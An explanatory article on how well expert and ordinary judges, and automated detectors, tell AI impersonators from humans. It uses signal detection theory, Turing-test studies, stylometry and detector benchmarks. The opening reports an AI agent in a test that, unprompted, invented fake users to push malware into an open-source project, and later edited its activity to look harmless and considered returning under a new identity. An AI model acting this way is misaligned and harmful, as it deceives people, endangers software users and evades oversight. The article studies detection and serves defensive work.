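# Telling AI impersonators from humans when the judges are experts and the stakes are high

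## The problem, and how signal detection theory describes it

People now mistake AI systems for humans in conversations, on telephone calls and behind online accounts. An impersonator is an AI system that presents itself as human, whether it runs alone or a human operator directs it. Editors, recruiters, bank staff and software maintainers have to judge, as part of their work, whether they are dealing with one. They may miss an impersonator, which can cost money or let malicious code through, or they may wrongly accuse a real person. How often a judge is right depends on the judge's skill, how ready the judge is to accuse and how common impersonators are, and a single score can easily fail to separate these three.

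In July 2026 the maintainer of myNetwork, an open-source program for scanning networks, had to decide whether to accept a code change from a user called miraholt31. A student, Demir, warned on the project's message board that the change contained hidden malware. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the miraholt31 account replied that the change was harmless, and that a second account, in the name of Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, agreed and pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An AI agent had invented both users while working on a hacking exercise set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI hacking attempt* recounts that Demir told Reuters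 the counterarguments made him second-guess himself, and that he learned only later that he had been arguing with a machine.

The attack was detectable from its code, so Demir could be right about the malware even if he mistook its author for a human hacker. A judge who has only the conversation to go on has a harder task.

### Which question the judge has to answer

Lena Brandt is an example of generic impersonation, which means passing as a human, but not as a specific one. The judge has to decide whether Lena is a person at all, and can only compare her with people in general, who vary widely.

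Targeted impersonation means passing as a specific real person. In June 2026 the news section of *Science* published a story under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. She had not written it, and the magazine removed it three months later. John Travis, the magazine's managing news editor, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* that his team and the story's sources had dealt with the writer only by email. The impostor also sent a pitch to *Nature*. In *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, Cutts (2026) relays Williams's account that two experienced editors, one of whom knew her personally, needed several rounds of email to realise that something was wrong.

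The judge in a targeted case can compare the message with old emails and known habits, and can check with the supposed sender, as *Nature*'s features editor did by contacting Williams. But the impostor borrows a reputation, and so starts with trust that an unknown engineer would have to earn. Knowing whether AI wrote the emails also doesn't settle whether they are genuine, because a con artist could type every word by hand and the real Williams could draft her pitch with a chatbot.

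It also matters who is running the system. With an autonomous AI, such as the agent in AISI's test, the question "is anyone there?" has a clear answer. When a human operator uses AI, every sentence may come from the machine, yet a person can still answer the phone. Editors at the science magazine *Undark* received a lucid, obviously AI-written pitch about military recruitment in the Vietnam War. They asked for a video meeting and eventually got a voice call with a young woman, perhaps a child, who did not know the material in her own pitch. She was human, but the editors needed to know whether the knowledge in the pitch was hers. A judge in this position also can't treat AI text as proof of bad faith, because many honest people use AI. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes a newsroom that let applicants for an engineering job use AI in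 their applications and still had to work out which applicants were real people.

The false Williams probably belongs with the human operators, though the evidence is limited. Cutts writes that there is no conclusive proof of AI use. She ran one of the emails through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which rated it 100% AI-generated. *Science* used the same tool on the pitch and first draft. Even a correct rating would not show who sent the text.

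### Two overlapping curves

All these judges must decide between two possibilities using evidence that does not settle which is true. Signal detection theory is the standard account of such decisions. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can detect a faint tone, and later applied it to juries, lie detection and medical diagnosis. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* applies it to a related problem, and distinguishes between readers' ability to tell real news from fake and their general tendency to call news fake.

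In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy starts by assuming that an observer combines all the evidence into one number. For an editor reading a pitch, the phrasing, the speed of the replies and the absence of any named researcher all feed into one overall impression of how much this looks like AI. That impression varies among human writers, some of whom write generic, promotional prose, and it varies among AIs too. In the basic model, each group forms a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same standard deviation, but the AI curve has a higher average. Where the curves overlap, a human who writes stiffly leaves the same impression as a fluent AI, and the judge cannot tell them apart without more evidence.

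So the judge needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Labeling an AI case "AI" is a hit, and labeling it "human" is a miss. Labeling a human case "AI" is a false positive (psychologists usually write "false alarm"), and labeling it "human" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI cases that the judge labels "AI", and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of human cases that the judge labels "AI". These two rates describe the judge's whole record, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

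From these two rates one can work back to the curves. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The false-positive rate is the area of the human curve to the right of the criterion, which puts the criterion −z(F) standard deviations above the human average. By the same reasoning the hit rate puts it z(H) standard deviations below the AI average. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the averages:

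d' = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves. At zero the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. A negative value can come from chance in a small sample or from a judge who mixes up the response buttons (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). It would also appear if judges found the machines more human than the humans.

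The place of the criterion gets its own number, which counts standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The judge favours neither answer when c = 0, leans towards "AI" when c is negative, and leans towards "human" when c is positive. Conventions differ, so comparing studies requires checking how each one defines c. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Landy measures c from the average of the lower curve, so an unbiased observer scores d'/2 instead of 0.

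In a small sample, a judge may catch every AI case, say 20 out of 20. The hit rate is then 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI cases, which gives 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. False positives get the same correction. Because experts are scarce and studies of them are often short, the correction can noticeably affect their d' values.

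### Same sensitivity, different verdicts

Suppose one judge labels 80% of AI cases and 20% of human cases as AI. Then d' = 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and c is zero. A more suspicious colleague labels 95% of AI cases and about 48% of human cases as AI, so d' is 1.64 − (−0.04), again about 1.68. The two judges distinguish AI from humans equally well, but the second needs less evidence to label a case as AI. The table adds a trusting judge with the same sensitivity and shows how accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, changes with the base rate. The base rate is the share of all cases that are AI.

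| Judge | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d' | c | Accuracy if 10% are AI | Accuracy if 50% are AI | Accuracy if 90% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 48% | 1.68 | −0.80 | 56% | 73% | 91% |
| Trusting | 52% | 5% | 1.68 | +0.80 | 91% | 73% | 56% |

Accuracy in the table ranges from 56% to 91%, although all the judges are equally good at telling AI from human. Their ranking also reverses with the base rate. The trusting judge scores highest when 10% of cases are AI, and the suspicious judge scores highest when 90% are. A judge with no sensitivity, who answered "human" every time without looking at the evidence, would score 90% when 10% of cases are AI, well ahead of the even-handed judge.

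In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, no one could explain the disagreement until researchers realized that it was partly due to different response biases. Radiologists were then told to read every image with a liberal criterion first, and to re-read the positive ones with a strict criterion.

Editors may be moving their criteria. After the Williams affair, *Nature*'s features editor, Brendan Maher, told Columbia Journalism Review, "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me." Mistrusting every newcomer raises both the hit rate and the false-positive rate without, by itself, changing d'. The additional false positives hurt the junior writers Maher was worried about.

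One way to avoid depending on a single criterion is to plot the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible criterion. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the criterion moves from far right to far left, the curve climbs from "never accuse" in the lower left corner to "always accuse" in the upper right. All three judges in the table lie on one such curve. For a judge with no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal. Greater sensitivity bends it towards the top left corner, where the judge catches every AI and accuses no humans. The area under the curve (AUROC) runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and equals the chance that a random AI case scores higher than a random human case. For d' = 1.68 it is about 0.88. AUROC suits software detectors, which usually output a score and let the user choose the cut-off. Experimenters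 can also plot an ROC curve for human judges by asking how confident they are; answers on a five-point scale give four points on the curve.

The curves also give the likelihood ratio for any piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the source is AI than if it is human. The ratio is the height of the AI curve at that point divided by the height of the human curve. In the basic model, it equals e^(d'k) at k standard deviations to the right of the midpoint. With d' = 1.68, it is 1 at the midpoint and about 5.4 one standard deviation to the right. The suspicious judge in the table says "AI" even on some evidence that is nearly four times more probable if the source is human, while the trusting judge says "AI" only when the evidence is nearly four times more probable if the source is AI.

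To get the odds that the correspondent is AI, the judge must multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds before the evidence came in. If one case in ten is AI, those prior odds are 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 5.4 raises them to about 3 to 5, which still favours a human. The best position for the criterion therefore depends on the base rate, and also on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Forced choice and the single case

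Many experiments avoid the criterion altogether. In a forced choice the judge sees one human and one AI and must say which is which. The sensible strategy is to pick whichever looks more like AI, and no cut-off comes into it. If the two impressions are independent, the difference between them has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, and the judge is right whenever that difference is positive. So

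share correct = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ turns a point on the standard bell curve into the area to its left. This is the same number as the AUROC. The even-handed judge from the table would score 88% in a forced choice, against 80% on single cases, with no change in ability. Some of the gap between published results comes from nothing more than this. A related trap is that forced-choice sensitivity, if one computes it directly, comes out √2 times larger, at 2.38 for a judge whose single-case d' is 1.68.

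A forced-choice score can't simply be converted and applied to an editor's inbox. In a forced choice, the judge knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. An editor with a single pitch has no second one guaranteed to be human, and the day's post may contain no impersonators or dozens. The Markup's hiring editor received more than 400 applications within 12 hours and had no way of knowing beforehand what share were fake. He compared applications with one another and found phone numbers that recurred under different names and answers that followed the same four-sentence pattern. This helped a great deal, but he never had a pair that he knew contained one human and one machine.

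The larger difficulty is that a forced-choice score does not measure the judge's criterion. It contains no false-positive rate, so we can't use it to predict how many honest applicants a recruiter would turn away. If the model holds, the score determines the ROC curve, but not the recruiter's point on it. We also can't assume that working judges will choose a good point. Landy reports that when one answer is much more common than the other, observers typically shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

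The conversion also depends on the two impressions being independent. If the human and the AI answer the same questions on the same topic, whatever makes one answer look odd may make the other look odd too, and comparing them cancels this out. Performance in the pair would then overstate how well the judge could do with either answer alone. Forced choice is also not entirely free of bias, despite its reputation, since people often favour one position, such as the second of two, regardless of what appears there.

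### What the model takes for granted

Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal standard deviations "particularly suspect", and it may be wrong for impersonators. The output of one AI system under one set of instructions might vary less than human writing does, while the output of many systems with many personas might vary more. In either case d' depends on the criterion. Suppose the AI curve has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the human curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge who sets the criterion at 0.5 gets 75% hits and 31% false positives, which gives a d' of 1.17. If the same judge moves the criterion to 1.5, the rates fall to 50% and 7%, and d' rises to 1.5. A researcher could easily mistake this change in criterion for learning. A single pair of rates can't be used to check whether the standard deviations are equal, which is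 a good reason to collect confidence ratings and report the AUROC.

Curves with unequal spreads also cross twice, so the best rule has two cut-offs. If AI cases are more spread out than human ones, a message at the extreme human end of the scale, full of slang and typing errors, may be more likely to come from a machine than one near the middle. A judge who uses a single threshold would classify that extreme message as human.

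Signal detection theory also assumes that the AI cases come from a fixed distribution. This is true of tones in a hearing test and roughly true of tumours on an X-ray. d' therefore describes a judge together with a particular set of cases, and a figure measured with one model, prompt and kind of conversation may not hold for another. An opponent that adapts breaks the assumption. When the agent in AISI's test met a public challenge to its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Moves like these can shift the AI distribution towards the human one while the judge is still deciding.

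## How well ordinary judges tell AI from people

Most evidence on ordinary judges comes from versions of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to say which is the human. If interrogators can't do this reliably, the machine passes. Turing meant the test as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. Philosophers still argue about whether it is one, but the test directly measures generic impersonation. It is also a forced choice, so its scores convert to d'.

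### Five minutes with a human and a machine

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games among 284 people, of whom 126 were undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both chats side by side and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the AI's replies according to their length, so that speed alone would not expose it. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

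The main AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news. The other version added a persona prompt, an instruction to play a human character, in this case a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, some interrogators met GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

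| AI witness | Instructions | How often interrogators picked it as the human | Interrogators' accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Plain | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |

The values in the last column come from applying the forced-choice formula in reverse, starting from the share of correct answers. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27% of the time, so z(0.27) is −0.613, and multiplying by √2 gives −0.87. This treats all the interrogators as one judge, so the result describes the group, not any individual.

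The same model went from +0.51 to −0.87 when Jones and Bergen added a persona to its instructions. They chose that persona after trying five prompts and seven models. Testing a model with plain instructions can therefore badly overestimate how well people would detect it if someone had worked on the prompt.

Students did somewhat better than Prolific workers, but they still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human in 69% of games, compared with 76% for the Prolific group. For LLaMa, the figures were 45% and 65%. Jones and Bergen suggest that students had an advantage because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch.

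### What a negative d' means

A judge who guesses at random gets half the pairs right on average. Interrogators who are wrong 73% of the time must be responding to some real difference between the witnesses but misinterpreting it. Reversing their verdicts would make them right 73% of the time, for a d' of +0.87.

Jones and Bergen explain this by the interrogators' assumptions. An interrogator can only compare a witness with their own ideas of how humans and AIs write, so a machine that fits their idea of a human better than a real stranger does will be judged the human. These ideas can be wrong. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

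The result also depends on the human witnesses, who were strangers typing short messages with no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be a slangy 19-year-old. The d' of −0.87 compares the AI with these particular people, and the same AI might have won less often against livelier ones.

### What the interrogators asked

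In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. Half the games included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Far fewer interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human (19%), tested its awareness of its surroundings (13%) or quizzed it on knowledge and reasoning (12%).

Interrogators were among the least accurate when they asked about human experiences or the weather. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of writing on these subjects, so they can probably answer such questions easily. The most accurate interrogators used rarer strategies. Some typed nonsense words or hit random keys, and others tried to override the model's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. These messages may take a model outside the kind of conversation it handles well. But Jones and Bergen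 did not assign strategies, so the interrogators who used these may simply have been better judges.

To explain their verdicts, interrogators most often cited writing style (27% of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when they rested on how the witness handled questions, such as whether it always asked a question in return, or on the witness not knowing something that any AI would know. The second cue stops working if the model's prompt gets it to feign ignorance.

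### More time and another language

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants, extending it from five minutes to a fixed fifteen. The conversations grew to a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games (d' = −0.33) and LLaMa in 56%. They rejected ELIZA in 83%.

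Both the model and the time allowed changed between the studies, so the fall from 73% to 59% does not show that extra time helps. LLaMa offers a fairer comparison because both studies used the same model with the same persona. Among Prolific workers, its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. Extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but it did not raise their accuracy above 50% against either model.

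In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) removed the time limit and ran the test in Finnish. They expected Finns to detect an AI more easily, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Thirty-six people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. With so few games, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about a third to two-thirds, so the results don't rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer and an instruction to match it, which removed a possible clue.

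The Finnish study bears on how much human help an AI impersonator needs. Bergen suggests in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release on the American tests, that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen had the model devise its own persona. They described the experiment and asked it to propose a suitable prompt, and it came up with a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves sentences unfinished and sometimes forgets details. The American researchers had arrived at a similar character by trial and error.

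Judges in the study were also misled by colloquial Finnish. In 23 rounds of questioning, they cited it as a sign that the writer was human. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and the judges were unsure in the other 6. Colloquial language was a reasonable thing to look for, because language had been the most reliable giveaway in earlier experiments of this type, where the impostors were people pretending to belong to a group. In this study, however, the impostor was a machine whose prompt asked for everyday expressions.

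### Evidence in the text and evidence the judge uses

A low d' can arise in two ways. The AI's messages may be so similar to human ones that no judge could tell them apart, or they may differ in ways that the judge fails to use but a better judge could. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two, calling the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout.

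The researchers used a psychological test called Strange Stories, in which people read about a character who lies, jokes or misunderstands, and then explain the character's behaviour. They paired correct human answers with correct answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5, about 120 pairs for each model. More than 3,800 people judged one pair each. Some had to pick the human's answer, and others the AI's.

Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features of the text, including length, spelling errors, repetition and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. So GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but its answers still contained most of the evidence needed to identify them. Human judges' performance fell far more. Their sensitivity (d') dropped from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5 when they had to find the AI,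 and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, scored 2.09 and 2.01 respectively on these two tasks.

These values are not on the same scale as the −0.87 in the American test. Zhao and colleagues count a hit when the target comes first and the judge answers "first", and a false alarm when the target comes second and the judge still answers "first". They then take z(H) − z(F) and leave out the √2 correction for forced choice. Dividing by √2 gives figures that can be compared:

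| Judge and task | As reported | Divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|
| People, finding GPT-4's answer | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| People, finding the human's answer beside GPT-4's | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| People, finding GPT-5's answer | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| People, finding the human's answer beside GPT-5's | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, finding GPT-5's answer | 2.09 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, finding the human's answer | 2.01 | 1.42 |

The method also limits how high a score can go. Zhao and colleagues calculate d' separately for each pair of answers, from four judgements in each order. The usual correction for perfect scores turns four hits out of four into 90% and no false alarms into 10%, so a flawless judge would score only 2.56 before the division by √2. GPT-5's scores are near that limit, so they probably understate its sensitivity. The correction also lowers the human scores, but by less.

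Much of the human judges' loss of accuracy seems to come from continuing to treat length as a sign of AI after it stopped being one. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's were not, but they had denser punctuation and fewer spelling errors. Judges made little use of those differences, although frequent chatbot users adjusted better when they had to find the AI.

People were also clearly better at finding the AI in a pair than at finding the human, which is strange because the two problems are logically the same. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to find the human, and might have recorded somewhat better scores if they had asked them to find the AI.

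The comparison between people and the classifier is a little unfair, because the classifier learned from labelled examples while each person saw one pair and got no feedback. GPT-5 was also not told to pass as human, and a persona prompt can easily ask for spelling errors. Still, disguise does not remove all the evidence. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a subset of the American transcripts, and the best one picked the human 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the original interrogators and 40% for those who faced a persona.

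### Group chats where people did better

Human judges appear to do much better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). In its TuringHotel experiment, 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted in rooms of four, identified by letters instead of names. After three minutes of open conversation, everyone had to say which of the others in the room were human. The people were 72% accurate.

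How impressive the 72% is depends on the scoring, which the researchers describe inconsistently. They write that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. But they also report that judges found 66% of the humans, and that only half of the participants judges named as human were human. These figures make more sense if the 72% is the share of individual labels that were correct. In that case, about 28% of the participants being judged were human, and someone who called everybody an AI would also have scored 72%.

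The judges still did better than chance. The same figures imply that they labelled about 75% of the AIs and 34% of the humans as AI, a d' of about 1.07. That is well above any d' interrogators achieved against a persona in the American tests, and close to what they achieved against ELIZA and plain GPT-4o.

The models probably explain a good part of the difference. TuringHotel ran four small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while LLaMa has 405 billion. A prompt gave each model a personality, but the models still did not chat like the people around them. Humans wrote an average of 5.3 words per message, and the AIs wrote more than three times as many. The AIs also sent about three and a half times as many messages and made half as many spelling errors.

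The setting may also have helped, because a participant who posts long, tidy messages in a fast group chat stands out against several others at once. Thirteen of the 17 people also had a background in computing, but the group was too small to show whether that made a difference.

### Asking the questions or reading the answers

Many judges only read a suspect's exchange with someone else, as a person might who came across Demir's argument with the two invented users of myNetwork. They can't follow up a suspicious answer or see how long each reply took, so one would expect them to do worse than judges who can ask questions.

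An early experiment seemed to confirm this. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave students 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the people who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. But the interrogators had been recruited through social media, so the gap could have reflected differences between the two groups.

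A year later, Rathi, Bergen and Jones ran both versions at the same time in *Judging the Judges*, with students from one population. Interrogators questioned a single witness for up to five minutes and said whether it was human or AI. Fifty other students then read 50 transcripts each. This time the interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

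Because each verdict concerned one witness, the experiment also shows false-positive rates, which a forced-choice test does not. Interrogators labelled 60% of AI witnesses and 29% of human witnesses as AI, for a d' of 0.81. For readers, the figures were 53% and 27%, with a d' of 0.69. Both groups leaned slightly towards answering "human".

Readers also did worse than chance against the best persona, GPT-4o instructed to write informally and make mistakes. They labelled it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for actual humans, which gives a d' of about −0.38. So having to choose between two witnesses does not alone explain the negative values in the American tests.

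Live questioning may still be useful. An interrogator who spends five minutes on small talk has little more to go on than someone who reads the transcript later. Rathi and colleagues suggest that their interrogators may not have known which questions to ask, or that even good questions may no longer expose these models reliably. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody told the interrogators what to ask.

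### Judges with little at stake

None of these judges stood to lose much. The students took part for course credit, the Prolific workers for a fee, and the Finns for a chance at one of four €50 gift cards. A recruiter who could reject a real applicant, or a bank employee who could let an impostor through, has more reason to be careful and often more time. Jones and Bergen leave open whether judges like these would do better. They propose paying interrogators for accuracy, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and letting people practise with feedback.

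The averages may also hide some good judges. In the five-minute test, each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with its persona only once, and one correct verdict can't show whether a judge was skilled or lucky. The 27% who judged correctly could therefore include a few people who can reliably spot the machine.

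## What style gives away, and how machines read it

In the Strange Stories experiment, a simple classifier that used measurements such as length, spelling errors and punctuation detected evidence that human judges missed. Measuring writing style to infer who or what wrote a text is called stylometry, and scholars applied it to disputed books and essays long before language models existed. Today's detectors use much more than counts of words and commas, and the best ones almost never mistake a human for an AI on English documents of several hundred words. But impersonators often write much less than that, and detectors make many more mistakes on chats and short emails.

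### Comparing two profiles

Alexander Hamilton and James Madison each claimed to have written the same twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, a series of American political essays from the 1780s. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever, and the disputed essays matched Madison's usage.

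In stylometry, analysts measure function words such as "upon", "the" and "but", which hold sentences together and carry little meaning of their own. These words are useful because they appear in texts on any topic and writers rarely choose them deliberately. Analysts also measure punctuation, sentence length, spelling and layout.

To compare two texts, an analyst turns each into a profile, which is a list of such measurements. The features have different scales, so the analyst subtracts a reference group's average from each measurement and divides the result by that group's standard deviation. The distance between two profiles is the average absolute difference across all features. The literary scholar John Burrows proposed this measure in 2002 and called it Delta.

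Suppose an editor has a large archive of one contributor's articles and receives a new 2,000-word draft under the contributor's name. The numbers in the table are invented, and the standardized scores are in brackets.

| Feature | Average of all contributors | Standard deviation | Her archive | New draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" per 1,000 words | 60 | 8 | 52 (−1.0) | 64 (+0.5) | 1.5 |
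| "but" per 1,000 words | 5 | 1.5 | 8 (+2.0) | 3.5 (−1.0) | 3.0 |
| Commas per 1,000 words | 60 | 15 | 45 (−1.0) | 75 (+1.0) | 2.0 |
| Words per sentence | 21 | 4 | 17 (−1.0) | 23 (+0.5) | 1.5 |

The four differences average 2.0. To interpret that number, the editor needs to know how far the contributor's genuine articles usually are from the rest of her archive, and how far other people's articles are from it. If hers are typically about 0.5 away and other people's about 1.8, someone else probably wrote the draft. As in signal detection theory, the two sets of distances overlap, so the editor has to choose a cut-off. A real analysis would use hundreds of features.

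This comparison tests whether a particular person wrote the draft, which is the question in targeted impersonation. It would not show whether a false author was a machine. Testing whether a human or an AI wrote the draft requires a different reference set, with writing by many people and many AI systems, but needs no samples from the supposed author.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human writing with the output of eight language models in five domains. AI text consistently had a more varied vocabulary (higher lexical diversity) and higher entropy, a statistical measure of unpredictability. Most other features depended heavily on the model and the domain, so a sign of AI in one kind of text may be useless in another.

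### What each kind of detector measures

Token-probability methods exploit the way language models write. A model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks a likely one. The detector runs a text through a language model and checks how probable each token was. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

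N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token number i after reading the tokens before it. If four tokens had probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, the perplexity would be about 2.8, as if each token had been one of 2.8 equally likely options. Low perplexity is evidence that AI wrote a text, but formulaic human prose is predictable too. A text can have a varied vocabulary and still have low perplexity, because a language model has learned which words tend to follow which.

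DetectGPT, an open-source detector, tries to avoid this problem. It makes small changes that preserve the text's meaning and measures how much less probable the text becomes. A model's own wording tends to be near a peak of probability, so most changes make it less probable, while changes to human wording have less effect. Its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, is faster and more accurate, according to *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025).

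These methods need no labelled examples, so anyone can apply them to a new subject, but the results may be poor. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested Fast-DetectGPT and six other detectors on models and subjects that were new to the detectors. They argue that researchers should report the hit rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, and by that measure the detectors often did badly. An AUROC can hide this weakness because it also covers cut-offs that would wrongly flag many human writers as AI.

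Trained classifiers learn from large collections of texts labelled "human" or "AI". Nobody has to specify the features, because training adjusts the classifier until it separates the two groups. Pangram is a neural network of this type. Its makers repeatedly look for human texts that it labels AI and train it further on those.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the detector's AUROC as 0.9916, its false-positive rate as 0.0041% and its miss rate as 0.34%. These figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts, because an ROC curve with those two error rates at one point has an area of at least 0.996 under it. The AUROC probably comes from a harder test. In the basic bell-curve model, the AUROC corresponds to a d' of about 3.4 and the error rates to a d' of about 6.6.

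Other trained classifiers can be far less accurate. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that Pangram's error rates were near zero, while open-source alternatives labelled up to 78% of human texts as AI.

GPTZero, another commercial detector, belongs partly to both groups. It uses perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across a text, and its makers also train it on examples.

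A general language model can also act as a detector if the user asks it whether a text is AI-written and why. Until recently this worked badly. Many people ridiculed the literary magazine *Granta* when it asked Claude about a prize-winning story in May 2026. By the end of the year the best general models had caught up with the specialist tools.

### General models match a specialist

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Each model saw one document at a time, with no web access or writing samples for comparison. It had to judge separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. The table gives the verdicts on prose for the three strongest models and for Pangram 4.1.

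| Detector | Fully AI texts labelled AI | Human texts labelled AI | Human ideas in AI prose, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 83.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | Not scored |

Gemini's false positive rate of 0.01% is one error among 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram made none. That is too few errors to rank the two detectors, because even one with no false positives in a sample this size could have a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

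All four have a d' between 5 and 6, while the groups of human judges in the previous section never got much above 1.1. Values this high depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption, but the gap is enormous. The tasks also differ, since these documents averaged 751 words and most of the AI texts came from models that were not trying to pass as human.

The models are weakest on text in which a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, and they labelled 17–19% of these texts as human prose. Some of those errors reflect a strict definition. The researchers counted any text that had passed through an AI as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts because it labels a text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing.

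One of the authors, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs, and the company gave the project free credits. The main result hardly favours Pangram, since cheaper, general-purpose rivals performed at the same level. Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. But the researchers left Pangram out of the hardest group, where it might have scored badly. They also used Pangram to decide which recent news articles were human.

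Other tests support Pangram's low false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text, and Pangram flagged two. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested an earlier version of Pangram, along with GPTZero, on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT, and neither detector flagged any.

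### Naming the lab and the author

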